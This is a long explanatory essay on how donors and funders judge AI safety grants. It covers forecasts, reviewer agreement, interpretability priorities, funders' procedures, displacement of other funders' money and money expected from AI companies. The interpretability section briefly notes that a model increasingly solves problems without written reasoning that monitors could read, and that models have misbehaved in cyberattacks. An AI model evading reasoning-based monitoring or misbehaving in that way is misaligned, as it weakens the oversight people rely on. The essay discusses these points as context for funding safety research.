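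### Forecasting what a donation will change

Reviews like these come years after the donor has paid. In August 2026, FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* made predictions for 18 AI safety proposals that were still seeking funding. Its author works at FutureSearch and used the company's own AI forecasting tool, so the study also advertises a product.

For each proposal, the question was whether somebody outside the project would, by the end of 2028, take a costly and publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work. FutureSearch chose a specific action for each one and left out projects that didn't suit the question, such as a shared workspace and a show that raises public awareness of AI risk. The tool predicted each outcome if the donor gave none, part or all of the amount requested. The forecast for no donation allowed for other funders stepping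 in.

All 54 forecasts cost only $57. Dividing the full request by the added percentage points gives the price of each point. These are six of the 18 proposals:

| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Chance with no donation | Chance with full request | Full request | Cost per added point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two results | 16% | 26% | $50,000 | $5,000 |
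| ControlAI | 250 members of parliament support its campaigns | 39% | 70% | $1,000,000 | $32,000 |
| Tarbell Center | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | 78% | 81% | $171,000 | $57,000 |
| Transluce | Two AI companies or government institutes document using its tools | 21% | 31% | $1,960,000 | $196,000 |
| Timaeus | Two outside groups use or extend its methods | 46% | 49% | $589,000 | $196,000 |
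| Forethought | Two official policy documents rely on its research | 12% | 21% | $2,900,000 | $322,000 |

ControlAI campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, and Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems. A percentage point costs about six times as much at Transluce:

ControlAI: $1,000,000 ÷ 31 ≈ $32,000

Transluce: $1,960,000 ÷ 10 = $196,000

This doesn't make ControlAI the better donation, because the two forecasts give the chances of different outcomes. A donor should choose Transluce if two documented uses of its tools would reduce the risk more than six times as much as 250 politicians' names. FutureSearch's forecasts contain no information about that ratio, and FutureSearch warned that the order of its list didn't show which proposals were most worthwhile.

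The prices also depend on where FutureSearch set the target. ControlAI had about 120 to 130 names that counted, so it needed roughly four more a month to reach 250. FutureSearch thought that $250,000 would add 25 to 45 names, or one for every $5,600 to $10,000. Adding 40 names would change the forecast outcome if the total rose from 220 to 260, but not if it rose from 150 to 190. The tool also predicted diminishing returns, with ControlAI's first $250,000 buying 15 points at about $17,000 each and the next $750,000 buying 16 at about $47,000 each.

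For Transluce, much of the difficulty comes from what companies disclose. Anthropic mentioned using Docent, one of Transluce's tools, in the report it published with Claude 4. The main reports from Anthropic and OpenAI since then don't mention Transluce's tools. Transluce says many people use Docent, but private use wouldn't count towards the outcome, even if it made the models safer.

FutureSearch compared its tool with an ordinary AI agent, Claude Code, on three of the proposals. For ControlAI, Claude Code put the chance without a donation at 55%, compared with 39% from FutureSearch's tool, partly because Claude Code accepted the campaign's own count of supporters. That 16-point gap is larger than the forecast effect of giving ControlAI $250,000. The estimates for a policy group differed by 17 points, and there Claude Code found favourable evidence that FutureSearch's tool missed. The estimates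 for Transluce differed by four points.

By the end of 2028, people will be able to see which outcomes happened. But each proposal will have received only one amount of money, so nobody will see what would have happened with a different amount. Forecasts of what a donation adds will remain largely untested unless a funder randomly chooses which of several similar proposals to fund and compares the results.

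### Whether experts can recognise a good proposal

Most funders rely on expert reviewers, sometimes with a scoring rubric. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how far AI safety researchers agree about which proposals are good. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote 135 research proposals on 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs who discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

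Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% overall when Baig and colleagues compared the revised preferences with those of researchers from a different discussion. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the first researcher reported strong confidence.

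For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs where a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. Estimated agreement on these pairs was 77%. This is the study's best-known number, but it applies to unusually clear cases. Grantmakers also have to decide on proposals that leave reviewers unsure, and on those the researchers agreed no more often than chance.

These results don't prove that reviewers have no judgement. The proposals came from one AI model and may have been more alike than real applications, and each researcher had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Reviewers who can't rank two decent proposals may still recognise a hopeless one. But agreement is easier to achieve than accuracy. Nobody carried out the 135 projects, so even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that the researchers were right.

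AI models did worse at predicting the researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, matched them on 60% of the pairs at its highest reasoning effort, but only 48% at its lowest. The others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers could talk to each other and the models couldn't. One author conceded that it would be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

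With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. Still, a donor has little reason to use these models to choose between research proposals. The task for FutureSearch's tool was easier in one respect, because its questions were about public events that will either happen or not.

### A research bet that its backers changed

Interpretability research shows how a field can look productive for years and then change its aims. For most of its history, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explained that over the previous year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

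Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, and safety staff increasingly need tools they can use now. They often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so this method may catch less in future. Anthropic's staff also need to explain why its models have misbehaved, for instance in cyberattacks on real systems. Translating a model's internal activity into text looks more achievable than understanding all of it. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

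Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to working on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and using experiments to measure progress.

It is hard to judge whether a 2020 donation to interpretability research succeeded. The research hasn't achieved its original aim of complete understanding. But the new monitors may draw heavily on that earlier work, in which case the donation did good in a way that its theory of change didn't include. Counting papers and citations wouldn't have shown the donor that the original aim was not being met, because the field kept producing plenty of both.

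The shorter horizon gives the researchers better feedback, since they can plant misbehaviour in a model and see whether a monitor catches it. It also leads two of the best-equipped teams to put less effort into research that takes longer to produce results. That work is now more neglected, but the people who knew it best moved away partly because it was so hard, which is relevant to a donor thinking of funding it.

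### The debate over a GiveWell for AI safety

For several years, a writer known as Larks published an annual review of alignment research and the organisations behind it, which gave AI safety donors a public guide but did not estimate impact. The last one appeared in 2021. Larks later explained in *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* that the reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that it was never clear how many people they helped. Readers voted for them, but also for posts that took far less effort. Some donors said they had benefited, sometimes years later. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, once mentioned the reviews, but Larks knew of nothing he had done as a result.

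The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also publishes lists that discuss organisations one by one. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, reviews evaluators and funds, and leaves the choice of individual projects to them. This saves work, but a donor who follows its advice still depends on how well the fund judges its grants.

In 2025, Lydia Nottingham tried to start something closer to GiveWell and described the attempt in *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*. Nottingham began with more than 50 organisations and divided their work into "guarding" (checks that stop companies from building or releasing unsafe models) and "robustness" (making the models safer). Nottingham then narrowed the list to 13 non-profits whose robustness work might apply to superintelligence. Six of them were publicly asking for donations, and after about 20 hours Nottingham was still unsure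 how to rank those six.

One participant in the earlier discussion said charity evaluators work best when charities have a track record, do the same thing for several years, and work in a field that changes slowly, and when the best ones can use extra money that nobody else would give. Bed net charities meet all four conditions, but most AI safety projects don't. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Zabel gave interpretability as an example of research that can go in and out of fashion within a few years. This was more than a year before Anthropic announced its change. Organisations that work with one political party can also lose much of their value after an election.

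Zabel added that AI safety probably has far fewer small and medium-sized donors who would act on the results. An evaluator that guides less money has to improve donations more to justify its cost. One that costs $500,000 a year and guides $5 million has to make those donations more than 10% more effective. For GiveWell's $276 million grant for nets, an improvement of 0.2% would cover the same expense.

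Austin, of Manifund, thought few people have the skill to do such analysis, and that they would need thick skin because AI safety is a small field where people know each other. The large funders have little reason to publish their own analyses, since they will get their money anyway and publishing exposes them to criticism. Nottingham suggested letting experts comment anonymously, with ready-made reactions such as "Right idea, wrong team". Anonymity would make honest criticism easier, but also make it harder to tell whether a critic runs a rival project.

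The best argument for publishing estimates is that other people can correct them. Dickens built a rough model of the value of AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI models treat animal welfare. In the same discussion, Artūrs Kaņepājs replied within hours that the benchmark had cost about $30,000, roughly a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. That correction alone makes the benchmark look about ten times as cost-effective. Private estimates at a large foundation may contain similar mistakes, but fewer people can notice them.

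A single public ranking could do harm if donors followed it without sharing its assumptions. It might also favour whatever is easiest to measure. Nanda thought any evaluator would fail if it ignored the field's enormous basic disagreements, but saw some promise in estimates that depend on a stated worldview. For example, an evaluator could publish one estimate of what an extra $1 million would achieve if AI companies solve the technical problems themselves, and a second estimate for the case where they don't.

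That seems a better plan than copying GiveWell's single bar, especially if the evaluator also writes down what each project should produce by a certain date. Anyone could later check the expectations about papers, staff and adopted tools, though not those about catastrophe. Sempere had to supply many of those checkable expectations himself, more than two years after the LTFF had paid.

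## How funders decide on grants

AI safety funders decide on grants in different ways. At Coefficient Giving, a staff member investigates the group and argues its case to a colleague. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) scored applications from −5 to +5. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks a panel how much good each additional sum would do. None of their published procedures requires an estimate in microdooms or basis points.

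### Coefficient Giving

Most grants at Coefficient Giving start with its own staff looking for people to fund. Its *Grantmaking Process* describes the standard procedure. An investigator talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. If that person agrees to continue, the investigator examines the plan, the budget and the likely obstacles. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time. The investigator then sends a longer write-up to senior staff, who often decide within two weeks. A partner foundation does the legal checks and pays the grant. More than 99.5% of the grants that senior staff approve go through, so their decision on the write-up is effectively final.

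The funder also invites proposals. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy asked for work on AI governance, such as technical mechanisms for checking on AI developers and policies detailed enough for governments to use. It published six main considerations:

- whether the applicant's theory of change justifies the planned activities
- the applicant's record on similar projects
- the applicant's judgement under uncertainty
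- whether the applicant knows the risks and can respond to them
- whether the budget is cost-effective, given the goals and planned activities
- whether the amount of money suits the programme

It judged these "holistically", with no points or fixed weights. Even the fifth item covers only whether the budget makes sense for the planned work, not how much risk each dollar removes.

Staff do something closer to the usual effective altruist analysis earlier, when they choose what to look for. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for junior grantmakers, lists write-ups on the importance, neglectedness and tractability of projects the team might start. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that most of the job was attracting better proposals, for example by pitching research ideas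 to promising people. The grantmaker also called the team's technical strategy "underdeveloped".

In 2026 Coefficient Giving simplified this procedure. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and investigations are shorter. The funder took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It is moving faster mainly because transformative AI may be only a few years away, so a three-month delay matters more than it used to.

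Fewer approvals should let more mistakes through, though it's hard to say how many. If an investigator backs 20% of bad projects, and each approver independently misses the mistake 20% of the time, then 0.8% of bad projects get funded with two approvers and 4% with one. The real difference is probably smaller, because approvers mostly read what the investigator has written and so tend to make the same mistakes.

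After Coefficient Giving makes a grant, the investigator usually asks the grantee for an update about every six months. Coefficient Giving doesn't require formal reports by default, and it examines results most closely when a grantee asks for more money.

### The LTFF's scores

The LTFF gave each application to one of its managers, who weighed the benefits, drawbacks and cost and proposed a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average score passed a threshold. This threshold had historically been between 2.0 and 2.5, and was 2.9 in 2023.

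Averaging the managers' scores lets one manager block a project that the others rate highly. If two managers give a project 5 and a third gives it −5 because they think it harmful, the average is 1.7 and the project is rejected, while a project that all three rate at 3 is funded. Averaging therefore gives some protection against the unilateralist's curse, but it may also reject unusual projects that most of the managers strongly support.

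Managers take cost into account when they score applications, but they don't have to calculate anything. One LTFF manager once suggested comparing projects by microdooms averted per dollar. By 2025 the same manager thought such estimates were so hard to get right that funders "mostly just have to make best guess qualitative judgements". The fund instead published *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a list of lightly fictionalised grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, to show donors how good an application had to be to get funded.

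The LTFF has no current threshold because its managers decided in 2026 to close it. According to *Closing the LTFF*, they thought their other work was more valuable, and some of their favourite grants created legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. They chose not to pass the fund's name to a new team because they thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. This suggests that the fund relied more on those people's judgement than on written criteria that a new team could have used.

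The old managers will direct up to three quarters of the remaining money. The rest will start a successor fund with full-time staff. The successor expects most of its grants to be below $150,000 and plans to report quarterly on what it funded and why, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Some of the old managers will continue at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which uses the same scoring scale. Its page *Our grantmaking process* gives the threshold as "likely" between 2.5 and 3.

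### How the SFF combines several opinions

The SFF recruits a new panel of "recommenders" for each round. In 2024 they included Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The method works as follows:

1. An applicant normally has to win a "speculation grant" first. This is a quick grant from someone to whom the funder has given a small budget.
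2. For each applicant they assess, recommenders state the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how fast the value falls in between.
3. An algorithm lets the recommenders take turns. On each turn, the next sum goes wherever that recommender thinks it would do the most good, given what each applicant has already received.
4. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their numbers, and the algorithm runs again.
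5. The funder, mainly Jaan Tallinn, states in the same way how much it is worth deferring to each recommender, and can adjust the final amounts.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben each have $200,000 to divide among three applicants. The table shows how much they value each successive $100,000.

| Sum | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 to Alpha | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Second $100,000 to Alpha | 7 | 1 | 4 |
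| First $100,000 to Beta | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second $100,000 to Beta | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| First $100,000 to Gamma | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Second $100,000 to Gamma | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |

Ana starts with Alpha and Ben with Gamma. On her second turn, Ana rates more money for Alpha (7) above a first grant for Beta (6), so she chooses Alpha again. Ben likewise chooses Gamma again over Beta. Alpha and Gamma get $200,000 each, and Beta gets nothing, although both recommenders think fairly well of it. If the algorithm used the average of their values instead, Alpha would get $200,000, and Beta and Gamma would get $100,000 each.

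The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intends its method to generally favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). This suits hits-based giving, but it protects less against one person's mistake than the averaging used by the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Recommenders who object to a grant can have their disapproval marked beside it. In 2025, the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio was recommended for $667,000 despite two such marks.

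The table shows some results from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The Main Track had six recommenders, and the Freedom and Fairness tracks had three each. That year the SFF also added a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's numbers.

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
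| AI Futures Project | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $0 | $144,000 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |

FAR AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI resemble Beta, since much of their money came from the simulated average. PIBBSS, which supports researchers from other fields, depended almost entirely on the Freedom Track. But the tracks disagree less than the table suggests, because once one track has paid for a project, the others have less reason to add money. Two of the Main Track's recommenders also lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so they presumably left decisions about its funding to others.

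The SFF had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but it directed a total of $13.99 million. The funder's trust in each recommender can therefore matter as much as the recommenders' opinions of the applicants.

This method looks more like a cost-effectiveness calculation than the other main funders' methods do. It compares the value of the next dollar across grants, allows for diminishing returns and accounts for what others have given. But Ana's "10" has no unit, and the algorithm would treat it the same way whether she took it from a careful model or from her impression of a phone call.

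### Manifund, Lightcone Commons and Longview

Manifund's regranting programme gives budgets to individuals, who can each fund a project on their own judgement, without a panel. This is fast and lets them use knowledge that would be hard to explain to a committee, but the results depend heavily on whom Manifund picks.

Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, combines regranting with the SFF's method. Most of the LTFF's remaining money will pass through it. Evaluators rank projects by priority, and funders choose which evaluators to follow. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) gives an example in which one funder wants a project to receive up to $100,000 and a second wants it to receive up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second funder pays the last $50,000.

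Individuals with a budget can also pay a project immediately. If one of them gives $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to that project goes back into their budget. They can therefore make more grants if the evaluators later agree with them, but this feedback reflects only other people's opinions. The evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, which rewards them for winning funders' trust whether or not the projects work.

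Longview Philanthropy's grant recommendations include numerical predictions of the key outcomes and how likely they are. A forecast that a team will hire four researchers by June can be checked later, unlike a score of 3.2. Estimating how much the new researchers reduce the risk still requires judgement. Longview sends the reports on its private funds only to donors, so outsiders can't learn much from its record.

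### Green-Lowe's criticism

In June 2025 Jason Green-Lowe published a long attack on these procedures. He had led the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. Open Philanthropy, Longview, the LTFF, the SFF and a smaller funder, Macroscopic Ventures, had all refused to fund it, and it had run out of money to pay its staff. He therefore had a grievance as well as inside knowledge. He sent the five funders a draft a week before publication and said that none of their corrections changed his main point.

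Green-Lowe's first complaint was that funders had no written scoring rubric. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties, where applicants knew the rules in advance. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for raising their incomes. Independent judges scored the qualities that couldn't be counted, and everyone could see the final ranking.

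A rubric like this makes funders decide what matters most before an applicant can charm them. It also makes favouritism harder, because a judge who wants to help a friend has to write down something false. Green-Lowe wanted grantmakers to be able to overrule the points, but only if they explained why.

Green-Lowe also objected to vague rejections. Open Philanthropy wrote in an email that his group's counterfactual impact did not clear its "especially high bar" for advocacy groups, and that the group's strengths and weaknesses were "an imperfect match for its activities". It praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skill. Green-Lowe could find at most three of the six published considerations in the email, and no score on any of them. Longview said only that it had more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. The LTFF sent a form letter. One SFF recommender admitted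 to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me".

Green-Lowe still didn't know how many meetings, press mentions or edits to bills his funders had expected in return for about $2 million. He wrote that if they had told him in 2023, he might have aimed for those targets or declined the money.

Green-Lowe's third complaint was that the grantmakers were inexperienced. He looked up the AI grantmaking staff at the five funders and found nobody who had been a grantmaker at a mainstream foundation, though a few had worked for ordinary charities in roles other than grantmaking. He argued that they couldn't learn by trial and error either, because they get so little feedback on results. He thought this also let them drift towards funding researchers, whose work most of them knew best.

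He wanted each large funder to hire experienced political advocates and mainstream grantmakers, and to publish weighted criteria for judging grants. He estimated that Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants total over $100 million a year and that a foundation's overhead is usually 11% to 15%. By those estimates, a twentieth of the overhead would pay for at least $550,000 a year of work on rubrics.

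He suggested that smaller donors hire an analyst for about three months, for a total of $50,000. He thought this could make sense with a budget of only $100,000 if it doubled the good done per dollar, though the donor would then only break even because the fee takes half the money. With a budget of $500,000, the same improvement would raise the total good done by 80%.

Some of this is now out of date. Coefficient Giving has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, and *What's wrong with grantmaking* is to be followed by a course for AI safety grantmakers from the same author. But fewer approvals and faster decisions have moved Coefficient Giving further from the formal process that Green-Lowe wanted.

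### Replies to Green-Lowe

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that groups would game any published target. If funders counted meetings with Congress, a group could arrange hundreds of useless ones with junior staff. Green-Lowe answered that funders could also score the quality of the meetings. Restaurants know what is on a food inspector's checklist, but the easiest way to pass is still to wash the dishes. He thought few groups would bother to game a five-page rubric for a $1 million grant, especially if the funder could overrule the result.

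The restaurant comparison works because people already know clean dishes prevent illness. Nobody has shown that a meeting with a senator's chief of staff prevents a catastrophe, so a group could honestly improve its score by holding excellent meetings and still achieve nothing.

In another reply, an LTFF manager said that the fund deliberately chose people with different principles and so had no criteria that all of them shared. The manager also doubted that any functional fund in the world had "formalized grantmaking criteria". Green-Lowe had little trouble finding foundations that had such criteria. To address the managers' differing principles, he suggested that each grantmaker publish their own priorities, since applicants couldn't be expected to piece them together from old forum comments. At least one grantmaker has done something like this. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*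 limits its author's grants to work that might delay or avert unaligned superintelligence.

Separate rubrics for each recommender seem a good compromise. The SFF's method needs recommenders who disagree, and a single rubric would push them towards the same answers. Separate rubrics would keep the disagreement and let applicants see it.

The LTFF's form letter gave the more practical reason that the fund had too many applications to explain its decisions. It received 878 in the year to March 2023 and funded 263, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. An hour of feedback for each of the other 615 would have taken about 15 full working weeks, and most of the fund's managers had other jobs. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund's median response time was 29 days during roughly the same period, and feedback would have made applicants wait longer.

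Green-Lowe accepted that funders can't write to everyone, but he thought they should then publish their criteria and share the scores, which would take much less work per applicant. He also thought a funder without enough staff should hire more. A form letter from a small fund with part-time managers is easier to excuse than a short, unspecific email from a large foundation after months of correspondence.

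He was least convincing about cost-effectiveness estimates. He argued that if grantmakers can't guess how many microdooms a project averts to the nearest power of ten, they don't know enough to choose between projects and should fund every plausible one in the best category, which he took to be advocacy. But people can often rank things they can't measure. A grantmaker may have no idea whether a good interpretability team averts 0.1 or 10 microdooms and still have reason to think it will do more than a bad one. Choosing the best category would also require the kind of estimate he thought grantmakers might be unable to make.

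### Would a rubric improve decisions?

Staff at mainstream foundations told interviewers that clear goals help, and many foundations use rubrics, but Green-Lowe gave no evidence that those foundations choose better projects as a result. His best example is homelessness, where the points rewarded countable results, such as flats provided.

A rubric can make decisions more consistent even if nobody can check the outcomes. The researchers in the *TASTE* study mostly disagreed about which proposals were better, so a funding decision may depend a good deal on who happens to read the application. Shared criteria or more readers could reduce the role of luck.

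Averaging several readers' scores for a grant application can't remove errors that all the readers share. Suppose each reader's score contains a personal error and an error common to the whole field, each with a standard deviation of 1. One reader's total error is then about 1.4. Averaging four readers reduces it to 1.1, and no number of readers can bring it below 1. If a rubric gives too much weight to something irrelevant, it adds to the common error while making the readers agree more.

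The weights also need testing, because they can change which applicant wins. Suppose applicant A scores 9 for track record and 3 for the importance of the idea, and applicant B scores 4 and 9. If track record counts for 60%, A wins by 6.6 to 6.0. If it counts for 40%, B wins by 7.0 to 5.4. A homelessness funder could check after a few years which weights had picked the programmes that housed more people, but AI safety funders have no comparable results to test their weights on.

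Some people already think Coefficient Giving is too formal. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* criticizes it for relying too much on "legible signals of worthiness" and missing strange projects that could matter a lot. Awarding points for publications and past grants would probably make this worse, because those are the easiest things to score. New groups would be harmed most, because they have no record.

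Funders have a stronger reason to publish their criteria than to score applications by adding up points. Published criteria would let applicants see whether they had a chance before spending 20 hours applying, and would let critics challenge the criteria. Green-Lowe did this with a disability foundation's criteria, which gave five times as many points for having leaders with disabilities as for showing that a project was needed. Publishing criteria would have both benefits even if funders didn't know which grants reduce the risk from AI.

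Funders could also test part of a rubric with a small experiment. Two grantmakers could independently score the same hundred applications, using the rubric for only fifty of them, to see whether it makes them agree more. If they also predicted what each funded project would produce within a year, the funder could check whether teams with high competence scores deliver. This would not test the scores for theory of change.

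## What one more donation adds beside large funders

A donation to an excellent project can achieve very little if someone else would have funded it anyway. This matters a lot in AI safety, where one funder is far larger than the rest and expects much more money from new donors.

The average value of past work is a poor guide to what the next dollar will achieve. In the logarithmic workforce model, the first 350 people in AI safety averted an average of about 290 microdooms each, while the 351st averts 49. A donor who judged the field by its average would therefore overestimate the value of an additional donation about sixfold.

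The same thing happens inside an organisation. Its room for more funding is how much more it could spend before an extra dollar does less good than the donor requires. A research group might ask for $3 million. The first million would pay for experienced researchers and avert 5 microdooms, the second would pay for computing power and avert 2, and the third would pay for a larger office and avert half of one. A donor who wants to avert at least one microdoom per $1 million, which is Zhang's lower price, would find room for $2 million. A donor who can avert three per $1 million elsewhere would find room for only $1 million. The group may be honest in saying that it could use all $3 million, but neither donor can work out how much to give from that alone.

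### When someone else would have paid

GiveWell lowered its estimate for the Ituri nets by only 4% to account for displacing other funders' money. Displacement can be much larger for an AI safety group that already has a wealthy supporter.

A group might have a $1 million gap in its budget, 70% of which a large funder would have filled. If a new donor gives the whole $1 million first, the group ends up with only $300,000 more than it would have had, and the large funder has $700,000 to use elsewhere. If the group averts two microdooms per $1 million, the extra $300,000 averts 0.6 microdooms. The rest of the donation's effect depends on how the large funder uses the $700,000.

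| What the funder does with the freed $700,000 | Microdooms averted by that money | Total effect of the donation |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an equally good grant | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Makes a grant half as good | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Leaves it unspent | 0 | 0.6 |
| Makes a grant that adds one microdoom per $1 million | −0.7 | −0.1 |

In the second row, more than half of the effect comes from a grant that the donor didn't choose and may never hear about. Donors who trust the large funder can therefore worry less about displacement than donors who think its other grants are useless or harmful. The table may also overstate the effect, because groups usually pay for their most useful plans first, so the extra $300,000 would buy the least useful part.

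Sometimes a donation instead draws in other money. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that each dollar from another donor can then allow Good Ventures to give about one more. If the group above had such a limit, a $100,000 donation would bring it $200,000 and avert 0.4 microdooms. But Good Ventures would have used its $100,000 for something else. If that would have averted 0.1 microdooms, the donation's true effect is 0.3, still more than the 0.2 without the match.

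### How fast the largest funder is growing

In 2024 Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people). It committed $351 million in 2025 and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Much of this money goes out in very large grants. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is almost as much as it committed to the whole portfolio in 2024. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to control misaligned AI, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. A $50,000 gift to Redwood would add less than 0.1% to the amount recommended for it.

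If returns diminish logarithmically and the list of worthwhile projects stays the same, nearly tripling the budget in a year cuts the value of the next dollar to about a third. Coefficient Giving thinks the list has grown, because AI progress has brought more qualified researchers into the field and given them better tools. It also argued in 2025 that the field was still short of money, since philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change. That comparison shows that the field was small, but it doesn't measure what another dollar would have achieved.

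### The money expected from AI companies

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the company sold 980 million of them at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the pledged share was worth $112 billion at the offering price. Less than a month earlier, it was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price (Sataua, 2026).

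Anthropic's founders can still change their minds. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that the company's filing calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Two other sources of money are somewhat firmer. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a company-owned Public Benefit Fund, and employees have pledged shares that the company matches, in some cases three for one.

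The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued the stake at about $220 billion in May, assuming that OpenAI is worth $850 billion. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put it at about $130 billion in October, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion.

The table values all the Anthropic shares at the $83 offering price.

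| Source | Approximate value | When it could be spent | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion | Shares locked up for as long as a year | Undecided |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable | Possibly AI's effects on jobs; no lobbying |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and match | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | Each employee's choice |
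| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion to $220 billion | At least $1 billion planned for 2026 | Health, AI resilience and other causes |

Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known estimate of what these fortunes will add to giving each year. She counted $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees, and assumed that they would all like to spend 10% a year:

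($220 billion + $90 billion + $60 billion) × 0.10 = $37 billion

If the companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15%, the figure would approach or pass $100 billion. Ransohoff described these as intended sums and warned that actual spending could be much lower.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, discussed the estimate with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Berger thought that 10% wasn't a crazy assumption, but that the total depended on the value of two volatile companies and that nobody knew how quickly the giving would begin. In September he told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that he had "basically no idea" how large his organisation would become, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make their own choices.

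Reich thought the estimate could be far too high or far too low. In earlier waves of new wealth, rich people gave only about 1% or 1.5% a year. At that rate, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year, about a tenth to a seventh of her estimate. Reich also worried about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. Berger replied that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich answered that, despite this average, some people leave their money there for a lifetime. But he added that donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a strong reason to spend quickly, which could make the estimate too low.

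### How much could reach AI safety

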